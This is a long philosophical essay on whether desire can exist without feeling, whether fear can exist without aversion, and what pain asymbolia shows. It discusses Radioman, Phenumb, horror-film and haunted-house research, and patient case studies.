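Smithies's remaining argument relies on Radioman, a character the philosopher Warren Quinn invented in a 1993 essay. Whenever Radioman sees a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on, though he doesn't want to hear music, news or any other sound. Smithies adds that this is not a reflex, because Radioman won't press a button if he believes it is wired to explosives. He gets no pleasure from turning a radio on or from imagining that he does, and no displeasure from seeing one turned off.

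The argument assumes that wanting something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it. Someone who prefers gin to vodka has a reason to order gin, but a much stronger reason not to drink it if it contains petrol. Radioman seems to have no reason at all to turn on radios, even when nothing counts against it. It follows that he doesn't want to turn them on, although he is disposed to, so a disposition to act is not enough for desire. Smithies thinks the missing element is pleasure in the thought of turning on the radio.

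Thomas Scanlon, Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit dispute that every such desire gives its owner a reason to act. If they are right, Radioman could have a genuine desire to turn on radios and still have no reason to do so. Chalmers is inclined to say that Radioman does want to turn on radios, and that this gives him some reason to do so, though not an especially good one.

*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) distinguishes two senses of wanting. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, for whatever reason. In the more robust sense, they want only what genuinely attracts them. Radioman wants, in the behavioural sense, to turn on radios. Heathwood holds that only wants in the robust sense matter to a person's well-being, which would explain why turning on radios seems to do Radioman no good.

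Much of this dispute is about the word "desire". Smithies agrees that Radioman has a state that combines with his beliefs to guide his actions, and that Radioman feels nothing about it. Smithies says much the same of rats that seek out food they seem to find disgusting. If a preference is just a state that favours one outcome and tends to guide choice, then Radioman has a preference without feeling, and Smithies's own argument depends on Radioman being possible. The remaining disagreement is about whether such a state gives Radioman any reason to act, or makes anything good for him.

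### Wanting something because it seems important

Unlike Radioman, who can't say what is good about turning on a radio, a Vulcan physicist can explain at length why her experiment matters. Chalmers relies on this difference, and thinks a Vulcan's judgments about what is important clearly give her reasons to act. Quinn's view of Radioman fits Chalmers's position well. Quinn thought Radioman would have a reason to turn on radios only if he thought this led to something good, and the physicist has that kind of thought about her work.

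Smithies replies that evaluative beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for having reasons to act. Children and animals can act rationally on their desires without judging anything to be good. In an example from Nomy Arpaly, Huckleberry Finn acts rationally in helping Jim escape from slavery, although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. These cases suggest that evaluative beliefs aren't necessary. Chalmers can accept that, because he needs only the claim that they are sufficient.

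Smithies gives a regress argument that beliefs about value are not enough to provide reasons for action. If Radioman comes to believe, for no particular reason, that there is value in turning on radios, his belief is unjustified and can't justify an action, so he still has no reason to turn them on. If he has good grounds for the belief, those grounds justify the action, and the belief only passes their justification along. Either way, the belief provides no reason of its own. Smithies thinks pleasure can end the regress, because a person can feel pleased about something for no further reason, and that pleasure gives them some reason to bring it about.

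Chalmers answers that a similar regress threatens any justified belief, including beliefs about mathematics, and that philosophers have several familiar responses to it. Some beliefs might be justified without any support, by intuitions, or by how well they fit with one another. He sees no reason to think evaluative beliefs are harder to justify than mathematical ones.

The second half of the regress also has a gap. Even if a belief only passes justification along, whoever holds it still has a justification. A Vulcan with good grounds for thinking that malaria research matters has a reason to do it, whether that reason comes from her belief or from the grounds for it. To avoid this conclusion, Smithies would have to say that all such grounds depend on feelings, but he leaves open the possibility that morality gives people reasons that need not align with their desires. He can still say that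 such reasons wouldn't make the research good *for her*.

Smithies also accepts that people can act on judgment alone. Feldman describes a Kantian who wants to do his duty for its own sake and honestly says he gets no pleasure from it. If the man also feels nothing when he thinks about doing his duty or failing to do it, Smithies thinks it reasonable to say that he has no desire to do his duty and does it because he believes it is right. Chalmers would say that the Kantian has a *non-affective* desire. Both agree about what moves the man and think he can act without feeling anything about it.

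Chalmers takes the distinction between affective and non-affective desires from Melinda Vadas (1984). An affective desire is grounded in affect, as when someone wants good food because they will enjoy it. Chalmers's examples of non-affective desires are grounded in judgments, such as that science is important. Radioman fits neither description, because he doesn't enjoy turning on radios or think it worthwhile. "Desire without affect" therefore covers both desires grounded in judgments of importance and bare drives. Someone who keeps a tedious promise shows that a judgment can guide choice, but that is no evidence that a drive like Radioman's exists.

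Human judgments of importance also come from people who have felt pleasure and pain all their lives. Smithies doubts that a creature that could feel neither could judge that something was good or bad for itself. It might still judge that a proof was worth finding, but nobody has observed such a creature learning what "worth" means.

### Phenumb

Carruthers imagines a man called Phenumb who has conscious desires but feels nothing when he gets what he wants or fails to get it. His sight and hearing are as rich as anyone's, and he feels pain. When he fails at something, he believes that his desire has not been satisfied, and he often says that succeeding would have been worthwhile.

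Carruthers thinks that Phenumb obviously deserves sympathy when he has struggled for something and failed, even though he feels no disappointment. We can find out which of his projects matter most to him by asking. If a creature can't speak, we could still call one of its desires important if it would satisfy that desire before most of its others, or give up more to satisfy it. Phenumb's failure frustrates only his original desire, while an ordinary person's failure also frustrates the desire not to feel disappointed.

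What Phenumb shows about desire depends on which feelings he has lost. Carruthers describes him as lacking the feelings that come with success and failure, but doesn't say whether he enjoys looking forward to things. On Strawson's theory, as Smithies states it, Phenumb has no desires, because success and failure never please or displease him. On Smithies's own theory he may have many, because he may still enjoy looking forward to things. It is easy to imagine someone who daydreams happily about finishing the novel they are writing, and then feels nothing when they finish it.

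Phenumb would challenge Smithies's view only if he also took no pleasure in daydreaming. He would then be much closer to a Vulcan. Simply describing him as having "conscious desires" would assume something the hedonic theory denies, so the example couldn't be independent evidence against it.

### Affect that nobody feels

Mogensen takes an intermediate position. He argues that the desires that bear on welfare need affect, but that affect need not be conscious.

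Mogensen starts from the theory that getting what one wants makes one's life go better. Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford argue that if desires need not be conscious, this theory implies that a being with no capacity for consciousness could have a life that goes well or badly. Mogensen thinks their argument is too quick, because it may also apply to corporations such as Samsung, which arguably have aims and act on them but for which we do not feel sympathy.

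To avoid this result, Mogensen uses Heathwood's distinction, which L. W. Sumner had also drawn, between wanting something in the behavioural sense and being attracted to it. He illustrates it with President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1990 that he hadn't wanted to accept some Democratic demands but felt he had to. Bush did want to accept them in the behavioural sense, since he chose to, but the prospect didn't appeal to him. Heathwood gives the example of someone who craves the last slice of pizza but lets a friend have it. The craving lasts all evening, though they never wish they had chosen differently. They did what they most wanted to do in the behavioural sense, yet they seem to have sacrificed something, which makes sense if only desires that involve attraction count towards welfare.

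Mogensen then proposes that attraction is a positive affective state directed at the thing desired, or a disposition to have one. The state might be joy, contentment or awe. Aversion is the corresponding negative state.

He gives several reasons to think that such states can be unconscious. A driver trying to regain control of a car may be too absorbed to notice any fear, and realise how frightened they were only when the car stops and they see how far their fingernails have dug into the steering wheel. If people are conscious only of what they attend to, which he admits is controversial, the driver's fear was unconscious. He also draws on Jesse Prinz's theory that emotions register bodily changes and in doing so track things like danger and loss, since neither task seems to require consciousness. In some experiments, too, images that people didn't consciously see affected how much they drank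 without changing how they said they felt.

If this is right, a being could have the kind of desire that bears on welfare without ever feeling anything. Mogensen considers Kagan's story of a planet of unconscious robots that have friends and families. A scientist captures a small robot to cut it open, and its mother arrives and begs for its life. Mogensen agrees with Kagan that it would be wrong for the scientist to cut the robot open. Kagan thinks it would be wrong because the robots are agents, but Mogensen thinks it would be wrong because they have emotions, which corporations lack. Mogensen doesn't put much weight on the story, because it is hard to imagine a mother pleading desperately without imagining that she feels desperate.

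On Mogensen's view, a Vulcan who never feels anything pleasant or unpleasant might still have affect, because the valence of an emotion does not consist in how pleasant it feels. People enjoy horror films, for example, although fear is a negative emotion. If a Vulcan has no affect at all, getting what she wants is not good for her in itself. She might still benefit from other things, or deserve respect even if nothing could benefit or harm her. Mogensen is much more confident that welfare-relevant desire requires affect than that affect can be unconscious.

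On this view, Phenumb's achievements might benefit him after all, because he may have emotions without feeling them. But Carruthers suggests that Phenumb may be unable to perceive the effects of changing adrenaline levels on his nervous system. If his brain doesn't register these effects even unconsciously, on Prinz's theory he would lack the emotions that depend on them.

One objection to Mogensen is that he leaves out many ordinary preferences. People judge that one job would be better for them than another, or that they ought to give money to a charity they find dull, and they may pursue goals for years because of such judgments. Things can also draw a person's attention and guide their choices without any clear positive or negative affect. Phenumb could have preferences of both kinds, and a Vulcan could at least have those that rest on judgment.

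Mogensen can accept that all of these are preferences, since he denies only that satisfying them is enough to make someone better off. Many would also meet his condition, because it requires only a disposition. For example, someone who calmly prefers one pension plan to another would probably be glad to get it.

Feldman's example of Lois, which Heathwood discusses, gives Mogensen some support. Lois overhears visitors at a museum saying that it would be horrible to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees and wants it not to happen to her, but she remains emotionally neutral because she knows dinosaurs are extinct. Heathwood thinks that this satisfied desire makes her no better off than if she had never considered the question. Feldman used the example against a theory of happiness, and Heathwood (2022) includes his "objection from emotionless desire" among the important recent arguments about happiness.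 But Lois's desire is idle and requires no effort from her. It is less obvious that a Vulcan who spent thirty years searching for a proof would be no better off for finding it.

The pizza example is also weaker support than it looks. The person who gave up the slice had an unsatisfied craving all evening, which may be the whole reason they seem worse off. A Vulcan who gave it up would have no craving. To test whether satisfying a preference based on judgment is worth anything, we need a case in which no other desire goes unsatisfied. The Vulcan who finds her proof is such a case, and people who accept the full description still disagree about whether she has gained anything.

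## Whether there can be fear without aversion

Someone can calmly prefer one pension plan to another, but calm fear sounds like a contradiction. If a man said he was afraid of a dog, but that the fear wasn't unpleasant and he wasn't inclined to move away, most people would wonder whether he knew what "afraid" meant. Yet many people pay to see films that frighten them, and say they enjoy the fright.

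The man with the dog denies both felt aversion and motivational aversion. Whether he contradicts himself depends on what fear is.

### What fear is on the main theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker has the usual parts of fear, including an unpleasant feeling and a tendency to flee, but also has a dropped jaw and can attend to nothing but the bear. Theories differ over which of these the hiker could lack and still be afraid.

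William James identified fear with the feeling of bodily changes. Jesse Prinz thinks that fear tracks danger by registering these changes, but that it also includes a marker, "less of this!", which motivates us to avoid whatever caused the fear.

Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum identify emotions with judgments, so that to fear a bear is to judge that it is dangerous. But a bridge inspector can judge a bridge dangerous without being afraid of it. Solomon replies that emotional judgments include a desire, which in fear is the desire to flee. Another difficulty is that people standing on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon may be afraid while judging that they are safe. Patricia Greenspan's theory allows for this because it treats fear as discomfort at the thought of danger, and a person can have that thought without believing it. Christine Tappolet, who surveys these theories in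 the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, thinks that fear is more like seeing something as dangerous.

Nico Frijda sees fear as an urgent tendency to avoid something for protection. Constructionists think people make emotions out of more general ingredients. Lindquist (2008) describes someone who conceptualises their unpleasant, highly aroused state as fear.

| Theory of fear | Does the definition include felt aversion? | Does it include motivational aversion? |
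|---|---|---|
| Feeling of bodily changes (James) | No | Only if the impulse to run is one of the changes |
| Perception of bodily changes plus a marker (Prinz) | No | Yes |
| Judgment of danger (Solomon, Nussbaum) | No | Only if the judgment includes a desire to flee |
| Discomfort at the thought of danger (Greenspan) | Yes | No |
| Perceptual experience of danger (Tappolet) | No | No |
| Tendency to avoid (Frijda) | No | Yes |
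| Constructed experience (Lindquist) | Yes | No |

Hybrid theories, on which an emotion needs several components, can require both kinds of aversion. Constructionists also disagree with one another. *On the Nature of Fear*, in Scientific American, includes a definition on which fear occurs when an animal's brain constructs defensive actions for survival. That definition does not mention unpleasantness.

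On James's theory, the man with the dog may be telling the truth, since a racing heart isn't unpleasant in itself. Katerina Bantinaki points out that people have much the same bodily reactions when they see someone they are madly in love with. On Greenspan's theory, he has contradicted himself, but none of this shows what is going on in him.

### LeDoux's proposal to reserve the word for the feeling

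In a standard experiment, a rat hears a tone just before a mild shock, and after a few repetitions it freezes at the tone alone. Neuroscientists call this "fear conditioning" and the brain circuit responsible for it the "fear system". Joseph LeDoux, who did much of the research on this circuit, argues in *Coming to terms with fear* (2014) that these terms blur the distinction between conscious feelings of fear and the nonconscious processes that control defensive responses. He would keep "fear" for the conscious feeling and describe the rest in terms of threats and defensive responses.

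LeDoux traces the confusion over the word "fear" to John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, who excluded consciousness from psychology but kept the word and used it for a reflex. The confusion matters for treatment because people with anxiety disorders are bothered by the fear they consciously experience, as LeDoux says in an interview quoted by Medical News Today. A drug that stops rats freezing might not reduce that fear.

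One objection is that LeDoux uses a definition, rather than evidence, to settle a question that should be open. If only a conscious feeling counts as fear, unconscious fear is impossible, and Mogensen's driver, who noticed how frightened he had been only when the car stopped, may not have been afraid while he was skidding.

The objection is correct about unconscious fear, but Watson's usage settles the same question the opposite way, since it counts any animal with the reflex as having fear. LeDoux also claims that researchers shouldn't assume the same brain mechanisms produce the feeling and the defensive response, which could turn out to be false. Separate names for the feeling and the response make this claim easier to test, especially since reported fear, bodily changes and avoidance often don't rise and fall together in the laboratory.

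His proposal leaves open whether the conscious feeling of fear has to be unpleasant. In his terms, a rat that froze but felt nothing would have a defensive response without fear. A woman who felt terrified on a roller coaster but enjoyed every moment would have fear, perhaps without felt aversion.

### Why people enjoy horror

In 1990 the philosopher Noël Carroll coined the phrase "the paradox of horror" for the puzzle of why people seek out horror films when fear is supposed to be unpleasant and people normally avoid unpleasant things. Berys Gaut imagines a man called Norman who complains after a horror film that it wasn't scary enough. It would be odd to complain that a dentist hadn't hurt enough, but Norman's complaint makes sense because he wanted to be scared.

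Carroll himself thinks the fear is unpleasant but worth it. Vampires and werewolves don't fit our categories, so we are curious about them, and satisfying that curiosity means putting up with fear and disgust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Emotion* gives Gaut's objection that many horror films are about psychopaths, who do fit our categories. Other suggested rewards include relief, a sense of being alive, and insight into unpleasant truths. Bantinaki suggests practice in managing one's own fear. Such answers also explain why people sometimes walk out, since the fear can become too unpleasant for the rewards to make up for it.

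If any of these answers is right, Norman has both kinds of aversion. He dislikes the fear and is somewhat inclined to get away from it, but he has stronger reasons to stay.

Kendall Walton says that horror audiences aren't really afraid. A viewer who sees a green slime advancing on the screen makes believe that it threatens him, much as children make believe that lumps of mud are cakes. Walton calls what the viewer feels "quasi-fear", which can be very intense. He argues that real fear requires believing that one is in danger, and that the viewer doesn't believe this or act as if he did, since he stays in his seat and doesn't call the police.

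On this view, horror gives us no example of fear without aversion, because the audience lacks fear as well as motivational aversion, or at least the kind of aversion that leads to deliberate action. However, people can be moved by a newspaper report without doing anything about it, and nobody concludes that their sadness is fake. And someone near a cliff edge can be frightened by the mere thought of falling. Cinema audiences do show some motivational aversion. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films, lists shielding the eyes and withdrawal among viewers' reactions. It also describes an analysis of 530 papers in which students wrote about their experiences of horror films. About 75% reported anxiety and 46% disturbed sleep.

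Cappelli and Gaultier point out in *The Paradox of Tragedy, or Why (Almost) All Emotions Can Be Enjoyed* that calling the state quasi-fear also doesn't remove the puzzle. Walton thinks quasi-fear produces bodily and psychological reactions like those of fear. If it feels the same as fear, and fear feels bad, we still need to explain why anyone would pay for it.

Another answer is that the fear is real but not unpleasant. Alex Neill thinks that when people call an emotion painful, they are describing the situation it is about. The hiker's fear would then be no more unpleasant than Norman's, and only the bear would be bad. This is hard to believe, because someone having a panic attack in a quiet room feels terrible even though nothing about the room is bad. Gaut makes the more modest claim that fear is typically unpleasant, which leaves room for exceptions. Fear is still a negative emotion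 in those cases because the frightened person evaluates its object negatively.

Cappelli and Gaultier argue that horror films provide many such exceptions. People look forward to a frightening film eagerly, unlike revising for an exam, however useful they expect the revision to be. They are annoyed when the phone rings during a frightening scene. They also recommend frightening films to friends, but not in the way they would recommend regular exercise. Cappelli and Gaultier's explanation is that real fear comes with the belief that something that matters to us is under threat, and a cinema audience lacks this belief. The fear can still be unpleasant if the film reminds someone of a real threat. Cappelli and Gaultier also think the fear is enjoyable when it lets people experience a situation they want to experience, such as fleeing a monster on a spaceship, without the risk.

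Fear of fictional things would be the clearest case of fear without aversion if the viewer doesn't find the fear unpleasant and doesn't want to get away from it. But the evidence is mostly about the whole experience rather than the fear itself. Someone may look forward to a very hot curry all day and be annoyed if the waiter takes it away half-finished, but that doesn't mean the burning in their mouth is pleasant. In reply to a similar objection, Cappelli and Gaultier argue that eagerness fits better with a pleasant emotion than with an unpleasant one that brings rewards. That seems true of exams but is less clear for curry. They also decline to discuss whether fear of fictional things is similar enough to ordinary fear to be the same emotion. Their solution to the paradox doesn't depend on the answer, but anyone using it to prove that fear can exist without aversion would have to show that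 the two are the same emotion.

*Enjoyably Horrifying* (Studt, 2025) argues that fear can be pleasurable in a safe setting and still have negative valence. Like Mogensen, Studt separates an emotion's valence from how pleasant it feels. He defines valence as an evaluation of something as good or bad for one's interests, which he calls attraction or aversion. On this account, pleasurable fear lacks felt aversion but still includes a negative evaluation. That evaluation is close to motivational aversion, though a creature could presumably evaluate something as bad for it without tending to avoid it.

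Studt seems to disagree with Cappelli and Gaultier, who say that enjoyable fear usually has positive valence. Part of the disagreement may be about what the aversion is directed at. A viewer can want the heroine to get away from the man with the axe and also want the scene to go on. The viewer is averse to the man, but not to watching him or being frightened by him. The claim that there is no fear without aversion is more plausible if it means aversion to the thing feared than if it means aversion to the fear itself. But for a theory on which suffering is what matters, the unpleasantness of the fear is what counts.

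### What happens in a haunted house

Researchers at Aarhus University's Recreational Fear Lab have measured fear and enjoyment together. In *Playing With Fear* (Andersen, Schjoedt and colleagues, 2020), 110 visitors aged 12 to 57 wore heart rate monitors as they walked through a commercial haunted house in Vejle, Denmark. Actors dressed as zombies jump out at visitors there, and a man in a pig's head chases them with a chainsaw. The researchers filmed the visitors at the most frightening points, and independent coders analysed their behaviour, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear*.

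Afterwards the visitors rated how frightened they had been and how much they had enjoyed themselves, overall and for three particular jump scares. The team found that enjoyment increased with fear up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. Warren (2020), in *Not too scary, not too tame*, puts the peak at around 6 on a fear scale from 0 to 9. Mathias Clasen, one of the researchers, writes in Anglo Files (2023) that people have traditionally expected enjoyment to rise in a straight line with fear.

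The heart rate data showed a similar pattern. Visitors' fear increased with the size of the large-scale fluctuations in their heart rate, but their enjoyment was highest at moderate levels of small fluctuations lasting a few seconds, and lower at either extreme. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people enjoy a "just right" amount of arousal, and compare this to play.

The study shows that people can report both being quite frightened by something and enjoying it, which many laboratory studies with short film clips could not show. It doesn't show what made the encounters enjoyable, because the participants had all chosen to visit a haunted house and weren't randomly assigned to different amounts of fear. The Recreational Fear Lab's *Recreational Fear 101* says that the best level of fear varies between people, and that 32 percent of participants in one study liked horror only in certain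 contexts, such as with trusted friends.

### Why enjoying fear doesn't show that it lacks aversion

Jens Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, a member of the lab, has since pointed out that describing recreational fear as a mixture of fear and enjoyment is ambiguous. The description fits his wife, who enjoys the television series *True Detective* in spite of its scary parts, as well as people who enjoy a horror film because of its scary parts. In *Recreational Fear*, he suggests telling these cases apart by asking whether removing the fear would lessen the enjoyment.

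This is a better question than whether someone felt both, but a "yes" still doesn't show that the fear was free of aversion. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen himself counts people who enjoy the sense of achievement from braving a haunted house. Their pride depends on the house having frightened them, and may even depend on the fear having been unpleasant.

The inverted U has the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of fear brings 12 points of excitement, that the unpleasantness of fear equals the square of the fear rating, and that visitors' enjoyment is the excitement minus the unpleasantness. Enjoyment is then 27 at a fear rating of 3, peaks at 36 at a rating of 6, and falls back to 27 at a rating of 9, although the fear is unpleasant at every level above zero. We would get the same curve if the fear itself were pleasant, most of all at 6, and there were no separate excitement,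 so we can't tell from ratings of fear and enjoyment which explanation is right.

A person who enjoys a horror film may enjoy the excitement caused by fear and still find the fear itself unpleasant. *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film scenes* (2024) describes a sequence in which a frightening event increases arousal, the person experiences the arousal as excitement, and they enjoy the event if they judge the excitement desirable.

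The timing of the ratings also matters. A jump scare may be horrible for two seconds and then funny for ten. Visitors who rate it after leaving the haunted house will probably remember it as fun, but we can't conclude that they were having fun during the scare.

### Aversion without fear

Aversion without fear is much easier to find. Someone who finds spoiled food in the fridge feels nauseous and badly wants not to touch it. They have both kinds of aversion but need not be afraid. Their disgust need not come from worry about food poisoning, since most people would also be disgusted by a sterilised cockroach.

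Boredom is perhaps a clearer example because it involves no threat. A person bored in a long meeting feels bad and wants to leave. People disagree about whether boredom is an emotion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they don't confuse it with fear.

These cases are a problem for the view that fear is only a tendency to avoid something. Tappolet notes that people avoid both what they fear and what disgusts them, in both cases to protect themselves. One could distinguish the two by saying that fear protects against danger and disgust against contamination. But then the frightened person has to represent the thing as dangerous, so fear involves an evaluation as well as a tendency to avoid.

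Disgust also differs from fear in the cinema. Cappelli and Gaultier think it stays at least partly unpleasant even when people know that its object is fictional. They suggest this is because disgust is a response to the look or thought of an object, while fear is more a response to the situation. A bucket of fake entrails looks just like a bucket of real ones, but an actor with a chainsaw is much less dangerous than a murderer with one. If they are right, fear may be easier to separate from unpleasantness than disgust is.

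So disgust and boredom are cases of aversion without fear. A double dissociation also requires a clear case of fear without aversion.

### How to tell absent aversion from outweighed aversion

The haunted-house researchers could get closer to an answer by also asking visitors to rate how unpleasant the fear itself was at each scare, separately from how frightened they were and how much they enjoyed the encounter. If the rewards only outweigh the aversion, unpleasantness should increase with fear from the beginning, even while enjoyment is increasing. If moderate fear has no felt aversion, unpleasantness should stay at zero until fear is near the level where enjoyment peaks.

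Visitors would need separate scales for pleasantness and unpleasantness. On a single scale, someone who felt a lot of both might choose the middle and look as if they had felt neither. Visitors would also have to give their ratings as close to the scare as possible. Sensors can't replace these ratings. *Pandora's Box* describes a California Institute of Technology study in which 156 people went through a 17-room haunted house wearing wristbands that measured changes in their skin caused by sweating. This is a good way to track arousal, but people also sweat when they are happily excited.

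Another approach is to take away the rewards that come with the fear. Researchers could cut the ending of a film so that there is no relief, or show the frightening scenes without the story that makes people curious. People should then have a bad time if the fear was unpleasant, and be bored or indifferent if it wasn't. But these changes may also affect the fear. For example, sending someone through a haunted house without their friends takes away the fun of screaming together, but it also makes the house scarier.

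Even if visitors reported no unpleasantness, Walton could say that they weren't really afraid, because they knew the chainsaw wouldn't hurt them. A parachutist who believes there is a real chance she will die would be a better test. Suppose she says she is afraid of dying, unlike the brain-damaged patient S.M., who seems to feel very little fear of outside threats. If she finds the fear exhilarating and not at all unpleasant, she has fear without felt aversion. But she still has motivational aversion if she has to force herself to jump.

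## Patients who have lost one component of pain, fear or motivation

Strokes, infections and rare genetic conditions sometimes remove one component of pain, fear or motivation, and the patients can often say what remains. For example, neurologists have reported patients who say that a pinprick hurts and then hold out the other hand. Nearly all patients with such losses had felt and wanted things normally for decades beforehand, so they are weaker evidence about creatures that never had the missing component.

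### What a double dissociation shows

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a man known as H.M. Afterwards H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but could not remember a conversation from that morning. This alone doesn't show that short-term and long-term memory are separate, because remembering something for hours may simply be harder, and a weakened memory will fail at harder tasks first. But another patient, K.F., could reliably repeat only one or two digits and still learned new material about as well as other people. If a single process handled both tasks, damage to it could not impair the easier task and leave the harder one intact. Together, the two cases are good evidence that the processes are at least partly separate.

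One well-documented patient in each direction is enough for this argument, so it doesn't matter much if a condition is rare. Symptoms that occur together are weaker evidence that one process underlies them, because a stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, and neighbouring parts of the brain may do unrelated work.

Even if two processes are separate, the experience they produce may not have two parts. A shower mixes hot and cold water, and either supply can fail while the other keeps running, but the lukewarm water has no separate hot and cold parts. Likewise, two brain processes might together produce the pain of a burn, although that pain has no separate sensory and unpleasant parts. If one process failed, the patient might have a new kind of sensation instead of the old pain with a part missing. That would still be a sensation without felt aversion, but we would learn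 less from it about ordinary pain.

### Pain asymbolia

In 1928 the Austrian psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a condition they named pain asymbolia. When they inflicted pain on one patient, the patient laughed, jerked the palm slightly, said that it hurt, and stretched the hand further towards the examiner. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, trace the name to an 1870 lecture on aphasia (loss of language through brain damage), where "asymbolia" meant a failure to connect words and other signs with their meanings. Schilder and Stengel thought that their patient perceived pain but could not connect it with its meaning.

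*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), the strictest study, came sixty years later. It included only patients who were alert and cooperative and had no dementia, confusion or psychiatric history. They also had to perceive pain normally but show little or no movement or emotion in response to painful stimuli anywhere on the body. Six people met these criteria. Four had damage in the left hemisphere and two in the right, and all six had damage to the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the brain.

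Berthier and colleagues used heat, pinpricks and pinches on these patients, bent their joints too far, and squeezed their calves and Achilles tendons. None of the patients groaned or got angry with the researchers, and some laughed. The researchers also gave three of the six patients an electric shock of increasing strength. Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, report that these three first called the shock painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, against 3.9 for five healthy controls. Berthier and colleagues did not find this difference significant, although with so few people they could easily have missed a real one. The patients' endurance, meaning the gap between the current that first hurt and the current they could no longer tolerate, was on average over 600 percent greater than the controls'.

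Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, adds that the patients' hearts still sped up and they still sweated in response to things that would normally hurt. This makes it less likely that they had gone numb, though a body can also react to a stimulus that the person doesn't feel.

Their indifference extended beyond pain to threats of harm. Five of Berthier's six patients did nothing when researchers warned that they were about to hurt them. Patients in the older reports ignored hammers, knives and needles coming towards them, and some put their fingers into flames. A lorry nearly ran over one man even though he had recognised the sound of its horn. But one of Schilder and Stengel's patients still drank when thirsty, and Bain finds evidence that asymbolics can feel other negative emotions. At most, then, they have lost one kind of aversion in adulthood, sometimes only temporarily.

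### What asymbolics might have lost

The philosopher Nikola Grahek made these patients well known in his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007). He argued that they have pain without painfulness, meaning that they feel the sensation but not the unpleasantness or the urge to act that ordinarily accompany it. Bain compares their condition to a security system that detects an intruder but fails to sound the alarm.

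Grahek's account explains why someone would laugh at a pinprick, but not why they would ignore an oncoming lorry. As Bain points out, people who have never been able to feel pain still try to avoid injury, so losing the unpleasantness of pain can't fully explain this behaviour.

Colin Klein proposes that people with pain asymbolia no longer care whether their bodies stay intact. He thinks that a pain is a command from the body to protect part of itself, for example by keeping weight off an ankle. People with asymbolia still receive the command but experience it as if it applied to someone else. Bain takes this to mean that their pain is as unpleasant as anyone's but does not motivate them to act.

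Bain then asks why the patients say the pain doesn't bother them, and why they don't grimace. He also doubts that people's indifference to their bodies could stop an unpleasant pain from motivating them. In *When Pain Isn't Painful* (The Philosophers' Magazine), he gives the example of allodynia, in which a light touch causes agony. People with allodynia pull away even when they know the touch is harmless, so they aren't acting out of fear for their bodies.

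Bain's own account combines Grahek's with Klein's. He holds that a pain is unpleasant when the experience represents damage to one's body as bad, and that damage can seem bad in this way only to someone who cares about their body. Similarly, if two people watch a rock fall towards a vase, perhaps only the one who cares about the vase is afraid. On this account, asymbolics feel the damage but don't find the feeling unpleasant because they don't care about their bodies, which is also why they ignore the lorry.

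Frédérique de Vignemont offers a counterexample to Bain's account. Some people with brain damage feel that one of their limbs isn't theirs. They stay calm when someone threatens it, and some injure it themselves, but they can still feel unpleasant pain in it. Bain's account seems to predict that this pain would be neutral. He could reply that these people do care about the limb a little, but he would then need a way to measure care that doesn't depend on whether the pain is unpleasant.

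Grahek and Bain hold that people with pain asymbolia have a pain sensation without felt or motivational aversion. Bain reads Klein as saying that they keep the felt aversion and lose only the motivational aversion. A patient who leaves her hand under a pin behaves the same way on either account, so we have to rely on what patients say to choose between the two.

### Whether asymbolics feel pain at all

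Griffith and Kind think the patients' reports are much less clear than Grahek claimed. The psychiatrists Schilder and Stengel pricked a woman's left hand and asked whether it had hurt. She answered, "Well it hurts, but I don't know what that really is", wondered whether it was her heart, and touched her chest. The psychiatrists had used the word "hurt" first, and she couldn't say where the pain was.

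Many of the patients also had trouble with language. In five of the ten patients Schilder and Stengel reported on in 1931, the asymbolia cleared up along with an aphasia that affected understanding. Two patients remembered that someone had inflicted pain on them but said they had not felt it. In 1948 Jack Rubins and Emanuel Friedman described two patients who repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. Griffith and Kind cite this as a rare report of patients with little sign of aphasia, so the denials are hard to dismiss as confusion about words.

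They don't think the shock experiment settles the matter either. It shows that patients can tell when a shock reaches the strength that would normally hurt, but someone with fifty years' experience of pain might be able to judge this from other cues, without feeling any pain now.

Defenders of pain asymbolia reply that some patients had no aphasia and described their experiences as pain. They would also expect people whose pains had suddenly become so strange to be somewhat confused. The patients who never called anything painful may have been insensitive to pain and misdiagnosed by their doctors, but such mistakes don't show that no one has asymbolia.

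This is partly fair, since one good case would be enough to show a dissociation. But if we exclude everyone who denies feeling pain, the remaining patients report it because of how we selected them, and their reports are no longer a discovery about asymbolia. We would need an independent way to tell the two groups apart, and then at least one patient who speaks normally, locates the pain correctly and says without prompting that it hurts but isn't unpleasant. The old reports nearly provide this evidence.

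Griffith and Kind also argue that Grahek's position is inconsistent, whatever the evidence shows. He says that pain is essentially complex, that the asymbolic's experience is not complex, and that this experience is pain. These claims can't all be true, because if pain is essentially complex, an experience that isn't complex can't be pain. If Grahek replied that the sensation alone is enough for pain, then pain would be simple after all, and asymbolics would have it in its purest form, a conclusion he was trying to avoid.

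One reply is to deny that pain has an essence of this kind. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many natural categories are "homeostatic property clusters", groups of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Tigers usually have four legs and stripes because of how they breed and develop, but a tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger. If pain is also a cluster, evolution, genes and development normally keep the sensation, unpleasantness and withdrawal together, but a pain could lack one of these and still be a real pain. Grahek would have to say that pain is typically complex, which is enough for his account of the patients. The part-whole argument then works only against people who think that pain has necessary components.

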